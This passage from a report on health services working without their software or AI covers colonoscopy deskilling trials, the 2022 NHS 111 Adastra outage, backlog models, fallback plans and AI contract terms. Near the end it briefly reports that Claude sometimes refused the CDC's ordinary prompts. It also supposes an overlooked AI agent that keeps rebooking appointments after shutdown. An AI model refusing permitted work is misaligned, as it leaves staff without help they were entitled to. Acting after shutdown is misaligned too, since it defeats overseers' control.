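A trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, more closely resembled a real withdrawal. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers analysed 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

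The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The less experienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the trial began, and the others had done more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |
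| Six experienced | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before it arrived, once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). In the unadjusted figures, they appear to have kept some of the gain, but this is misleading. Three of them, who had started with fairly low rates, did only 14 to 25 examinations each after the removal, so they pulled the last figure down less than the first.

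For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. This interval rules out a decline as steep as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but allows a drop from 28% to about 23%. The Polish interval runs up to 0.89, so the two results are compatible with a modest loss of skill in both countries.

The trial might also have missed a loss of skill. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, and the resulting improvement could have hidden a decline. The trial's measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, many of which are adenomas that would count in the Polish figures.

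Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade after the AI is removed, which would reconcile their result with the Polish one. This is a reasonable guess, but they give a single result for the whole period after the removal. If detection fell sharply for two weeks and then recovered, the average would barely change, even though the drop would matter to a hospital that suddenly lost its AI.

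### Three years of working both ways

Doctors at a hospital in Yokohama, like those in Poland, alternated between working with and without AI. The hospital had installed it in half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, analysed 4,712 patients from 2021 to 2023, matching those examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before AI improved even in the rooms without it. Those with lower rates neither improved nor declined.

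This is useful evidence that alternating need not erode skill over several years. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the study covered only one hospital. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings reassuring but notes that some of the researchers developed the AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter offering another reading of the same data, reports that doctors in Yokohama found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers when they worked without AI. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, withdrawing AI could benefit some patients. But a much larger American study, of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, found no significant difference in cancer detection between hospitals with and without AI, so the Yokohama result may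 have another cause.

### Doctors who learn with AI

In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) use the term "never-skilling" for trainees' failure to learn a skill because of AI. They consider it a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling.

The best available evidence on colonoscopy suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six newly trained doctors in Kraków. Three had trained with the AI system used in the Polish study and three without AI, and all had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI. The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The doctors trained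 with AI also found more serrated lesions and spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel.

Frequent alerts during training may have taught them to look more carefully. But with only three doctors in each group, one or two talented people could account for the difference. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates range from 14% to 36%, so a five-point gap between two groups of three is not surprising. The confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points is narrow because of the 6,000 patients, and it doesn't account for how few doctors there were. The study makes it less likely that supervised training with AI badly damages skill, but it can't establish that AI makes better doctors.

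*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomized trials with 3,158 patients. AI helped these doctors find more adenomas while they were using it. The review's priority question for research is how well they later perform without it.

There is almost no direct evidence outside colonoscopy. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched for studies of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, including their unaided performance after exposure to it. The review included only one study of unaided performance after exposure, the Polish one, but it missed the Norwegian trial, which was published two months before the final search. Oettl and colleagues describe a study in which radiology trainees made fewer errors in scoring chest X-rays with AI, but it measured them while they were using the tool. No one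 appears to have tested how well radiologists or pathologists work after losing a tool they used routinely.

### Is a service worse off than before it had AI?

Using AI can do more good than harm even if a service loses skill, provided the AI found enough extra adenomas while it was running. The best figures for this gain come from a study in the US Veterans Health Administration that randomly chose which facilities received AI first (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*). Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 without it, a difference of 4.9 percentage points between the two changes.

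The agency has since decided to buy AI for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. If it lost the AI and its doctors returned to their detection rate from before the AI, they would find adenomas in about 980 fewer patients a month. If their unaided detection rate had also dropped by six percentage points, as in Poland, they would find adenomas in about 2,200 fewer patients a month.

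A 4.9-point gain from AI, sustained for three years, would outweigh a later six-point loss unless the loss lasted more than 29 months. On that basis, fear of deskilling is a weak reason to refuse a tool that works. But patients examined just after the AI was withdrawn would still get worse care than patients did before it arrived, and the earlier gains would not help them.

This calculation fails if the AI brought no real gain. Budzyń and colleagues argue that trials may exaggerate its benefit, because doctors in the comparison group may search less carefully after using AI on other patients. In their own figures, AI seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% compared with days when it was off, but both rates are below the original 28.4%. Zhou replies that their argument would apply only to trials whose comparison doctors had used AI. It can't explain the result in the veterans' study,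 where the comparison facilities had no AI.

The evidence conflicts on whether unaided detection falls after doctors get used to AI. It dropped in Poland, held up in Yokohama and did not change significantly in Norway, where doctors found polyps in 29.7% of patients before AI and 30.0% after its removal. There is almost no evidence on how quickly detection recovers, because none of these studies tracked doctors week by week after a withdrawal. Whether a service that loses its AI does worse than before it had any depends on both whether detection falls and how quickly it recovers.

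It is also unclear how much these changes affect cancer. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, a systematic review, found no evidence on whether AI reduces later cancers or deaths. Many of the extra adenomas found with AI are small and might never have caused harm.

### Keeping the skill

The most common proposal is for doctors to regularly work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off practice", either with patients or in simulations. Levartovsky and Kopylov want such sessions for trainees. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, suggest practice sessions without any digital aids. None of them tested the idea.

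The Polish results are a reason not to rely on scheduled practice without AI. Those doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations, far more than any hospital would schedule for practice, and their detection rate still fell. The Yokohama doctors worked without AI about as often and kept their skill. If AI did cause the Polish decline, time without it is not enough by itself to maintain skill. Doctors may also need to know what they missed, which they can't learn from an ordinary examination. They can learn this from simulations that use recorded videos in which experts have already marked the polyps. Simulations also let doctors practice without withholding AI from any patient.

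Another proposal is to have doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This suits chest X-rays, where the software can hide its result until the radiologist has written down a finding. During a colonoscopy, the software's box around a polyp appears as soon as the polyp comes into view, so the doctor would have to inspect the bowel twice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest research on such "cognitive forcing" techniques, but none of the studies of unaided detection tested whether these techniques preserve that ability. Teaching doctors about the risk is probably not enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained to understand AI still followed its wrong advice, although that trial concerned automation bias, not deskilling.

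Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This would reveal a decline in skill before the AI was withdrawn, though it would not directly protect anyone's skill. Hospitals would have to record whether the AI was on during each examination. The veterans' study had no such records, so its researchers could not tell which examinations had used AI. A quarter of the 124 doctors who answered its survey worried about relying on AI too much, and nobody could check whether they were right.

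Tracking also requires many examinations. A hospital would need about 820 without AI in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. A large department could do that many, but one doctor might do only a few dozen unaided examinations a year. Testing each doctor on the same set of recorded videos every year would be more practical. The hospital should run the first test before it introduces AI, because afterwards it can no longer measure how well its doctors worked before they used it.

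If a hospital loses the AI before doing any of this, it can ask a nurse or trainee to watch the screen alongside the doctor. Orzeszko and colleagues cite pooled research in which a second observer significantly raised adenoma detection. A second observer replaces much of what the AI did and needs no new technology, but every examination room needs a spare member of staff. Staffing and drills were also central when English urgent-care call handlers had to work without their software in 2022.

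## English urgent-care call handling without its software in 2022

At about 7am on Thursday 4 August 2022, call handlers in much of England lost the software they used to answer NHS 111, the phone line for urgent medical problems that are not life-threatening. Criminals had attacked the computers of Advanced, which hosted the software. Called Adastra, it was an ordinary record system, not AI. But handlers and clinicians went on sorting callers by urgency without it for at least two and a half weeks, and the organisations that run NHS 111 had to explain the effects in their monthly returns. Their explanations show in unusual detail how a triage service runs on its backup procedures.

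### What stopped and what kept working

The Adastra software managed each case from the first call to the last referral. Its uses included ambulance dispatch, out-of-hours appointments and emergency prescriptions, according to Computing's *NHS warns of growing paperwork backlog after cyberattack*. Digital Health's *Outage of Advanced's health and care solutions linked to cyber-attack* (2022) reported that 85% of NHS 111 services used it. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, reported that staff also lost access to patients' records during the outage.

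The phones kept working, so callers could still reach a person, and that person could still ask about symptoms. The effect on each provider depended on whose computers it used, as the providers' comments in NHS England's *IUC ADC August 2022* (2022) make clear:

| Provider | Its system | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HUC (Hertfordshire and nearby areas) | Adastra, hosted by Advanced | Staff used paper and other companies' software, and each call took far longer |
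| South Central Ambulance Service | Adastra, hosted by Advanced | No Adastra on 19 of the month's 31 days, with longer queues |
| Practice Plus Group | Its own copy of Adastra | Staff kept working on screen but had to refer patients by hand |
| South East Coast Ambulance Service | A different system | Staff kept working but lost the electronic link to an out-of-hours provider |
| North East Ambulance Service | A different system | A few calls from outside the area took longer |

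Practice Plus Group was one of only three NHS 111 providers that hosted Adastra themselves. Its copy was about as good a fallback as QRISK2's website had been for GPs, but the organisations receiving its patients, including pharmacies, had still lost theirs. *NHS 111 referrals outage* (2022), a notice from PSNC, the pharmacists' negotiating body, warned that many NHS 111 providers could no longer send patients to pharmacies electronically.

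Help from neighbouring providers was also limited. London's providers share calls, and about a fifth of North Central London's calls went to other providers that month. But those providers were busy too, and North Central London's provider blamed the sharing for longer queues. An agreement to take each other's calls is a weak fallback when all the providers use the same software supplier.

### Working on paper

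*Manual Call Sheets* (2023) is a two-page downtime procedure from BADGER, an urgent-care provider in the West Midlands. If Adastra fails, the duty team leader tells call handlers to work manually and hands out printed sheets. The handler writes down the patient's details and condition. A clinician then decides whether the patient needs advice, a treatment centre, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Clinicians phone the patients who need advice and write their findings on the same sheet. When Adastra returns, handlers type in the calls and write the new case number on each sheet. The manager on call must approve any extra staff the team leader needs for this.

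The procedure dates from 2010, and BADGER had reviewed it in April 2022, four months before the attack. It names the person who orders its use, and team leaders keep printed sheets in case the network is down. But it does not explain how clinicians would find a patient's medical history. It also requires staff to type in every call afterwards, which is easy after a few hours but a large job after three weeks. The only change recorded at the next review, in November 2023, was the removal of someone who had left.

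Working on paper slowed the service in two ways. The Isle of Wight's provider explained that handlers needed longer for each call, which left fewer of them free to answer the next one. Referring patients also took longer. Vocare, which answers calls in Cornwall, said its calls were longer because it was difficult to refer patients without an electronic link. Pulse's *NHS 111 cyber attack still affecting GPs* reports that GPs in urgent care resorted to sharing patient records as Word documents.

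One out-of-hours GP commented under the article that he preferred handwriting prescriptions and keeping notes in SystmOne to using Adastra, and that work had been "nicer and steadier". His month may have been quieter because fewer patients were reaching him. Staff will not always want a tool back, as was also the case with some of the radiology staff who lost their X-ray software.

### What the national figures hide

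The national totals look surprisingly good for a month in which so many providers reported slower calls. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, August 2022* (2022) gives these figures:

| Measure | July 2022 | August 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls received per day | 60,000 | 49,400 |
| Average time to answer | 394 seconds | 411 seconds |
| Calls answered within 60 seconds | 43.3% | 51.8% |
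| Callers who gave up waiting | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Assessed callers sent to the ambulance service | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Assessed callers advised to go to an emergency treatment centre | 11.2% | 12.2% |

More callers got a quick answer, yet the average wait went up, which can happen if waits become more unequal. If half of all callers waited 20 seconds and the rest waited 800, the average would be 410 seconds and half would get through within a minute, which is close to the August result. Providers that still had their software probably answered faster because they had fewer calls, while those on paper took longer. A health ministry that watched only the national average would have missed most of the disruption.

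Calls fell by 18% in a month, or 10,600 a day, which probably kept August from being much worse for the service. Missing data from Devon and South West London account for fewer than 700 of those calls. The time of year does not obviously explain the fall either, since NHS 111 received 61,800 calls a day in August 2021. Yorkshire's provider suggested that its recorded message about technical difficulties had put people off, and news coverage may have done the same. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these people went to a GP or hospital instead and how many went without help.

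The last two rows of the table mainly describe providers that still had working software, because those working on paper were often unable to submit data on what happened after a call was answered. The rows are therefore not evidence that handlers working on paper became more cautious and sent more people to hospital. There is almost no record from the outage of how well staff judged urgency without Adastra.

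### A slow return

On 10 August Advanced said reconnection would begin within days. The first customer was reconnected on 22 August, 18 days after the attack, and the Isle of Wight's provider on 26 August. Suppliers often can't know how long a repair will take, so a service should plan for an outage several times longer than the first estimate.

The London Ambulance Service came back online before some of the services that offered appointments, so it could not book those appointments. In September, HUC's call handlers were working faster with Adastra again, but its out-of-hours doctors did not yet have the full system. According to NHS England's *IUC ADC September 2022* (2022), Adastra kept freezing on the Isle of Wight, so the provider counted some cases twice. In London, staff wrote their own code to rebuild their reports.

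Data problems lasted longer. DHU, which covers six areas in and around the East Midlands, had no figures from Adastra for September. NHS England's *IUCADC Data Quality Statement October 2022* (2022) and *IUCADC Data Quality Statement November 2022* (2023) record the same gap for October and November. DHU's call handlers may have had the software back by then, with only the reporting link still broken. In late October NHS England invited bids for a contract called *National Pathways Light & 111 Resilience Support Model*, but it is unclear whether the attack prompted this.

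### The regulator's findings

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes the attack in its *Penalty Notice* (2025). On the evening of 2 August the attacker used a username and password to log in to Staffplan, another Advanced product, which did not require a second proof of identity. Within six hours the attacker had taken control of the wider network, probably through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two years earlier. Early on 4 August the attacker released ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

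Adastra asked for a second proof of identity at login, so a hospital inspecting its login would have found nothing wrong. The weakness was in another product on the same network. Advanced took several systems offline to contain the attack, including three products the ransomware had not reached. In all, 658 customers lost software for 18 to 284 days.

The regulator fined Advanced £3,076,320, about half of what it had first proposed, for inadequate checks for security flaws, poor control of software updates and the missing login protection. The company spent more than £21 million on its response, which was probably a stronger incentive to improve than the fine.

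The ICO found "no evidence of actual harm" to the people whose data Advanced held. This offers limited reassurance, because the finding rests on the lack of complaints to the regulator or to Advanced, and on Advanced's statement that it had no evidence of harm. Someone whose call about chest pain went unanswered would be unlikely to complain to a data protection regulator. The ICO also accepted that working from paper without electronic records could have harmed patients. A better test would compare deaths and emergency admissions among callers in areas that lost Adastra and in areas that kept their software, but no such comparison seems to have been published.

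Oxford Health, an NHS trust that lost Adastra and its main patient record system, told its board in late September that many staff had worked far beyond their contracted hours to keep services going. The main record system was still down eight weeks after the attack. Unpaid or exhausting overtime can hide a fallback's true capacity for a while, but a service can't rely on it for months.

### Measurements from other outages

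Studies of hospitals that lost their electronic records give some idea of the size of the delay. One study in *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review of research on such systems, found that surgical patients treated during an outage spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards than other patients. For a two-hour operation and a five-day stay, that is about 12 more minutes and five more hours. These delays are modest, but call handling could be delayed more because NHS 111 handlers mostly record and pass on information, while surgeons can operate without a computer.

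Those figures understate how strongly staff feel about outages. In *Assessment of implementation challenges of electronic medical record*, a survey at an Ethiopian hospital, 83% of respondents said losing the electronic record system had a high or serious effect on their work, but a third of them said the system made patients wait longer. People can depend on software even when it slows them down, because they no longer have another way to work.

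In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, who were scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems, found disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, at least 239 dealt directly with patient care, and more than half were back within six hours. The researchers could see which systems went offline and for how long, but not what happened to patients. CrowdStrike objected that they had not confirmed which of the hospitals used its software.

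Preparation seems to help a great deal, though the best example is an easy case. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut its system down from 2am to 3:30am for an upgrade. It had warned every department and built two small backup programs, one for reading records and one for ordering drugs and tests. Staff placed 22 orders through the backup, and these took an average of 19 minutes to complete. The backup worked, but a hospital places many more orders at ten in the morning, so the test didn't show that it could handle a normal day's orders.

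### Noticing that an AI tool has failed

Every handler knew within minutes that Adastra was down, and the outage itself took the software out of use. But when an AI tool starts assessing patients wrongly, its answers still look like the good ones, so someone has to notice the problem and then choose to give up the tool's help. TPP's faulty heart-risk calculator ran for seven years, and Philips' heart-monitoring service missed dangerous rhythms for two.

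In their white paper on AI safety, Joyce and colleagues give several reasons why hospitals miss such failures. Staff may not know that a program they use contains AI, so when something goes wrong they report a human mistake or nothing at all. Suppliers update their software often, and each update can change the risks. A consistent error may also never look like an incident, because every patient of a certain kind gets the same wrong answer.

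Duke University's hospitals have added an AI flag to the form that staff use to report safety problems. When someone ticks it, a clinician who specialises in AI joins the investigation, along with the two people accountable for the tool. This costs little and avoids a second reporting system, but it depends on an employee suspecting the tool, so staff would probably not have flagged the heart-risk calculator's errors. A registry run by the American College of Radiology addresses that weakness by pooling results from many hospitals' AI tools. One hospital may dismiss three odd readings in a year, but the pooled results can show the same pattern across fifty hospitals.

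A service that switches off only its AI tool normally keeps its phones, records and electronic referrals, so it loses less at once than services did in the Adastra outage. It may have more to do afterwards, because past decisions made using a faulty model need to be reviewed, whereas the cyberattack did not make Adastra's earlier records wrong.

### How a backlog grows

The rest of a plan depends on how much work a service can do without the tool. Suppose an urgent-care line receives 1,000 calls a day. With an AI tool that asks the first questions and suggests how urgent each case is, each call takes 8 minutes of staff time, and the staff can handle 1,050 calls a day. Without the tool, each call takes 10.5 minutes, and the same staff can handle 800.

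Each day without the tool leaves 200 callers waiting, so the backlog reaches 1,000 after five days. When the tool returns, the service can handle only 50 more calls a day than it receives, so it needs another 20 days to catch up, and the disruption lasts 25 days in total. If the withdrawal lasted 18 days, like the shortest Adastra outage, the backlog would reach 3,600 and take 72 days to clear.

The recovery is so slow because the service has only 5% to spare in normal times. Small changes to staffing or demand therefore make a large difference:

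| Change | Backlog after five days | Days to clear it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 20 |
| Extra staff handle 100 calls a day during the withdrawal | 500 | 10 |
| Extra staff handle 100 calls a day only after the tool returns | 1,000 | 7 |
| Extra staff handle 100 calls a day throughout | 500 | 4 |
| Calls fall by 10% during the withdrawal | 500 | 10 |
| Calls fall by 18% during the withdrawal, as on NHS 111 | 100 | 2 |

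The backlog takes seven days to clear after the tool returns. Extra staff reduce waiting more if they are brought in during the withdrawal than during those seven days, because the queue never gets as long. Both options use about 88 hours of extra staff time. Callers wait a combined 12,500 days with no help, about 5,800 with help after the tool returns, and 3,750 with help during the withdrawal.

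When demand falls, people may only be delaying their calls. If calls drop by 10% for five days, 500 people have not rung. If half of them ring once the tool is back, their 250 calls raise the backlog from 500 to 750, which takes 15 days to clear.

Typing up the paper records can delay recovery more than the queue does. Entering the 4,000 calls that staff will have handled on paper, at three minutes each, takes 200 hours, enough time to handle 1,500 calls with the tool. If the call handlers do this during their normal shifts, the service needs 50 days to catch up instead of 20. This makes the rule that let BADGER's team leaders ask for extra people to enter data more important than it looks.

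The calculation suits work that stays on a list until someone does it, such as calls that clinicians have promised to return, scans to read or referrals to send. It is less suited to incoming calls because some callers give up waiting, as about one in six did on NHS 111 even before the attack. Those who give up drop out of the backlog figures without having been helped.

### Writing the plan

The plan starts by naming owners. Joyce and colleagues recommend two for each tool, one who knows the clinical work it supports and one who understands the technology, even if an outside company supplies it. A separate team should check their plans. When an owner changes jobs, the hospital has to name a replacement to keep the plan current.

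The owners then set the triggers for stopping. Some are simple, such as a safety warning from the supplier, an untested software version or a sudden absence of alerts. Others need a regular check. On the invented phone line, clinicians could reassess 50 random calls a day without seeing the tool's answer. Suppose they normally disagree seriously with the tool on 2% of these calls, or one a day. If the rule is to stop at five in a day, chance alone will trigger it about once a year. If the rate jumps to 10%, there is a 57% chance that the rule will be triggered on the first day and an 81% chance within two days.

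That rule rarely catches a smaller decline. If errors double to 4%, it will detect the problem on only about one day in 20. A second rule, to stop after 14 serious disagreements in a week, would detect the doubling in slightly more than half of weeks and give a false alarm about once every year and a half. A service needs both rules because the first catches sudden failures and the second catches slow ones.

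Someone on duty must be able to stop the tool at any hour without asking permission. The attack on Advanced unfolded overnight, and a model can go wrong at night too. On the invented line, an unnecessary two-hour pause leaves about 17 calls waiting, which the service clears in eight hours. If the night shift waits 12 hours for a manager while the tool makes serious errors in 10% of cases, about 50 people get a dangerous answer. The shift leader should be the one who can stop the tool, and only the owners should be able to restart it. The University of Michigan took weeks to pause its sepsis alerts, which would be far too long for a tool that was missing heart attacks.

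Joyce and colleagues say a hospital should write the replacement workflow before it launches the tool. For the phone line, that workflow would include printed question sheets at every desk, a clinician who reads the completed sheets as they come in, and phone numbers for every pharmacy, clinic and hospital that normally gets its referrals electronically. Those organisations need a copy of the plan too, because Practice Plus Group struggled with referrals in August 2022 even though its software was working.

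Staff need a short message stating when the tool stopped and what to do with its earlier answers. If it stopped because of errors, someone should immediately list the patients it assessed since its last successful check, starting with those it classed as low-risk. A recording for patients that mentions only "technical difficulties" may deter someone having a stroke as easily as someone with a sore throat. A safer recording would name the symptoms that need an ambulance and tell people with minor problems where else they can go.

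The service has to take the sickest callers first because it can no longer help everyone on the same day. If 150 of the 1,000 daily callers are urgent, the staff can handle all of them immediately and still take 650 of the other 850. If they took calls in order, an urgent caller at the end of the fifth day would wait nearly a day, almost as long as a routine caller. But handlers can identify the urgent callers only by speaking briefly to everyone. Spending a minute on each caller takes as much time each day as about 95 full calls. This makes the backlog grow faster, but the screening is still worth doing.

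### Drills and the tool's return

A service has to try handling 800 calls without the tool to know that it can. Joyce and colleagues do not include drills, but a written workflow that nobody has used may fail on the first morning it is needed. In a small drill, a tenth of the handlers would work from paper for two hours while the others continued as normal, so that callers would hardly notice. The owners would time the calls, and clinicians would check the handlers' judgments of how urgent each case was. Regular drills should include the night shift and the newest staff. They also give people some practice at working without the tool, although the Polish endoscopists' results show that practice alone may not preserve a skill.

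Drills should measure strain as well as speed. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms (2019), in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, studied three Swedish emergency departments that spent 96 hours without their usual records, half of that time because of an unexpected failure. All staff rated their workload from 1 to 6 before, during and after. Call handlers could do the same in less than a minute per shift. A team that handles 800 calls a day but rates every hour as a 6 is unlikely to keep that up for three weeks.

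The paper records can help test the repaired tool before it returns to use. Handlers should first enter any details another clinician might need soon, such as new medicines, allergies and unfinished referrals. The tool's owners can then run it on calls taken during the withdrawal and compare its answers with the clinicians' decisions, without showing those answers to anyone treating patients.

On the invented line, 200 such calls would be enough to detect a large fault. A tool back at its usual 2% error rate would make about four serious errors, and one still at 10% would make about 20. If the owners accept up to ten serious errors, a repaired tool will almost always pass, and a faulty one will fail about 99 times in 100. The test would not reliably detect a 4% error rate, so the daily and weekly checks have to continue afterwards.

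The service should also bring the tool back gradually, as the NHS did with Adastra. A few handlers could use it for a day while the rest stay on paper and someone checks that referrals reach the pharmacies and clinics. If the model has changed, Joyce and colleagues would have the hospital review it again before it returns to full use. The hospital then needs the supplier to explain what went wrong and identify the version it is installing. The supplier may do neither unless the contract requires it.

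## Contract terms that keep a service running without the tool

Even a health service that can work without its AI tool needs the supplier to hand over the records, and often to keep the old tool running during the move to a new one. A supplier that is losing a customer has little reason to do either well unless the contract requires it. Several governments now publish guidance or model terms on this, but most of it covers the planned retirement of a tool, when both sides have time.

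### Australia's decommissioning plan

The Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which sets technology policy for Australia's federal government, launched a technical standard for AI in July 2025. It covers systems that agencies build or buy, including managed services. *Statement 40* of the standard requires a decommissioning plan.

| Criterion | What the agency must do |
| --- | --- |
| 142 | Define which parts of the system it will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose, and why |
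| 143 | Analyse how the loss will affect its work, the people involved and its legal duties |
| 144 | Tell staff, partners and users about the retirement |

The Southeast Asian hospital that closed its staff chatbot in February 2025 could have met these criteria easily, because the replacements were already running.

The criteria use the word "must", but agencies are only "encouraged" to begin applying the standard, according to IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework*. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI technical standard* makes agencies that adopt it accountable for meeting the required criteria. State and territory governments run Australia's public hospitals, so a federal standard does not bind them. It matters more to bodies such as the federal health department. For pilots, the standard is only guidance. It also excludes "human-repeatable scripts or processes", which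 might include a fixed formula such as the QRISK2 heart-risk calculator.

Statement 40 mentions keeping a service going only in a note about identifying alternatives, attached to criterion 143. Such notes are not mandatory unless the standard specifies otherwise, so an agency could analyse the impact, discover that it has no fallback and still meet the criterion. Criterion 144 also depends on having a schedule to announce, and there was none when the US health department removed Claude over a weekend. Statement 40 puts no duty on the supplier, because the standard leaves procurement to other guidance.

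The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41* requires agencies that shut down an AI system to keep records about it for later audits, and to wipe or repurpose its servers and cloud storage so that no data remain there. If a hospital did this and later learned that the tool had been faulty, it might have its compliance records but no working copy of the model for checking past patients. A decommissioning plan should therefore set a date before which nobody deletes the model or its saved outputs. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* adds that agencies must securely shut down individual AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. An agent that a hospital overlooked could keep rebooking appointments after everyone thought the system had been shut down.

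Australia also has model contract clauses for AI. In *New model clauses for AI*, Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) note that the clauses are not mandatory, but they expect other customers to copy at least some of them. The government's own lawyers, AGS, say in *Legal update no. 327* that buyers can adapt the clauses for ordinary software with AI built in. A longer contract template from the Digital Transformation Agency suits only two kinds of purchase, and the agency tells buyers to add terms for any other risks. The agency also promises a later version for AI that runs on the buyer's own computers. Hospitals would find that version useful, because software on their own computers would be the easiest to keep using after a supplier failed.

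### NHS guidance and the EU's model clauses

In Britain, the NHS guidance *Planning for managing legacy systems and decommissioning digital healthcare technologies* tells hospitals to agree the arrangements for decommissioning during procurement, before they deploy a tool. That is the best time to ask, because the supplier still wants the contract. The hospital then assesses the supplier's information under DCB0160, an NHS safety standard for organisations that use health software. It considers the replacement technology and the transfer of data, and writes a safety case for the decommissioning.

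The same guidance warns against keeping a tool that its developer no longer supports. Nobody then fixes bugs or watches for declining performance, and the hospital may take on liability for using the tool. A hospital with Behold.ai's lung cancer software would have had to consider these risks when the company went into administration, even if the software still ran.

The guidance is best practice, not a legal requirement. NHS Digital's *Can you manage and maintain this product after you adopt it*, part of a buyer's guide to AI, tells hospitals to ask how the supplier would handle product failure, updates and declining performance. It has only two sentences on decommissioning, and neither document offers contract wording. The NHS's standard terms for buying services fill part of the gap by requiring suppliers to test their own business continuity plans, normally every year, and letting the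 buyer add step-in rights. These terms cover services of all kinds. A supplier's test only shows whether the supplier can recover, so the hospital has to find out separately whether it can manage without the supplier.

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. The clauses are optional, and a buyer attaches them to a main contract. They cover AI Act subjects such as technical documentation, logs, human oversight and the correction of faults, as well as rights over data sets. The main contract must cover payment, liability and much of what a hospital needs when it leaves a supplier. A hospital can still use the clauses now to bind a supplier to some of the duties that the AI Act will not impose on suppliers of many medical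 devices until August 2028.

The EU's Data Act does more for a customer who wants to switch suppliers. As adopted in 2023, it lets customers of cloud services leave with no more than two months' notice. The supplier must then help with the move and keep the service running for up to 30 days, or up to seven months if a faster move is technically unfeasible. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve data. These rights probably cover many hosted AI tools, although there are exceptions for custom-built services. They are much less useful if the supplier has run out of money.

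### The American clause on lawful use

The US General Services Administration (GSA) released a draft AI clause on 6 March 2026 (GovWin, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026), a week after the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's own discretionary policies.

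The draft addressed whether a supplier may restrict what the government does with its model, which was the question behind the dispute between Anthropic and the military. It might also have helped the CDC, whose ordinary prompts Claude had sometimes refused. But the draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model, so refusals that came from training could have continued.

After industry objections, GSA published a new draft in June. It limited the government's use to the purposes of the particular contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final version at the end of September. The main changes listed in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) do not include a return to the "any lawful" licence.

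The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's normal purchasing rules that applies until the agency withdraws it or makes it permanent. Officials can also add it to existing contracts. GSA still has to complete formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, and had given no dates by October. It also planned to include the clause in its main catalogue of contracts from 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The final clause applies only to large language models and products that substantially depend on them, so it could cover a tool that drafts clinical notes but would not cover a typical sepsis alert or the colonoscopy software.

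A licence for any lawful use would prevent a supplier from forbidding particular uses, but it would not oblige anyone to keep the service running. The US health department lost Claude because of an order from the US president, and no right against Anthropic would have changed that. The licence would also have ended with the contract, and a right to use a hosted system is of little use once the supplier has switched off its servers. Apart from exporting data, the March draft did not require a supplier to help an agency move to a rival or to provide any service after the contract ended. The draft's terms on planned changes of model are more useful to a hospital.

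### Warning and time to test

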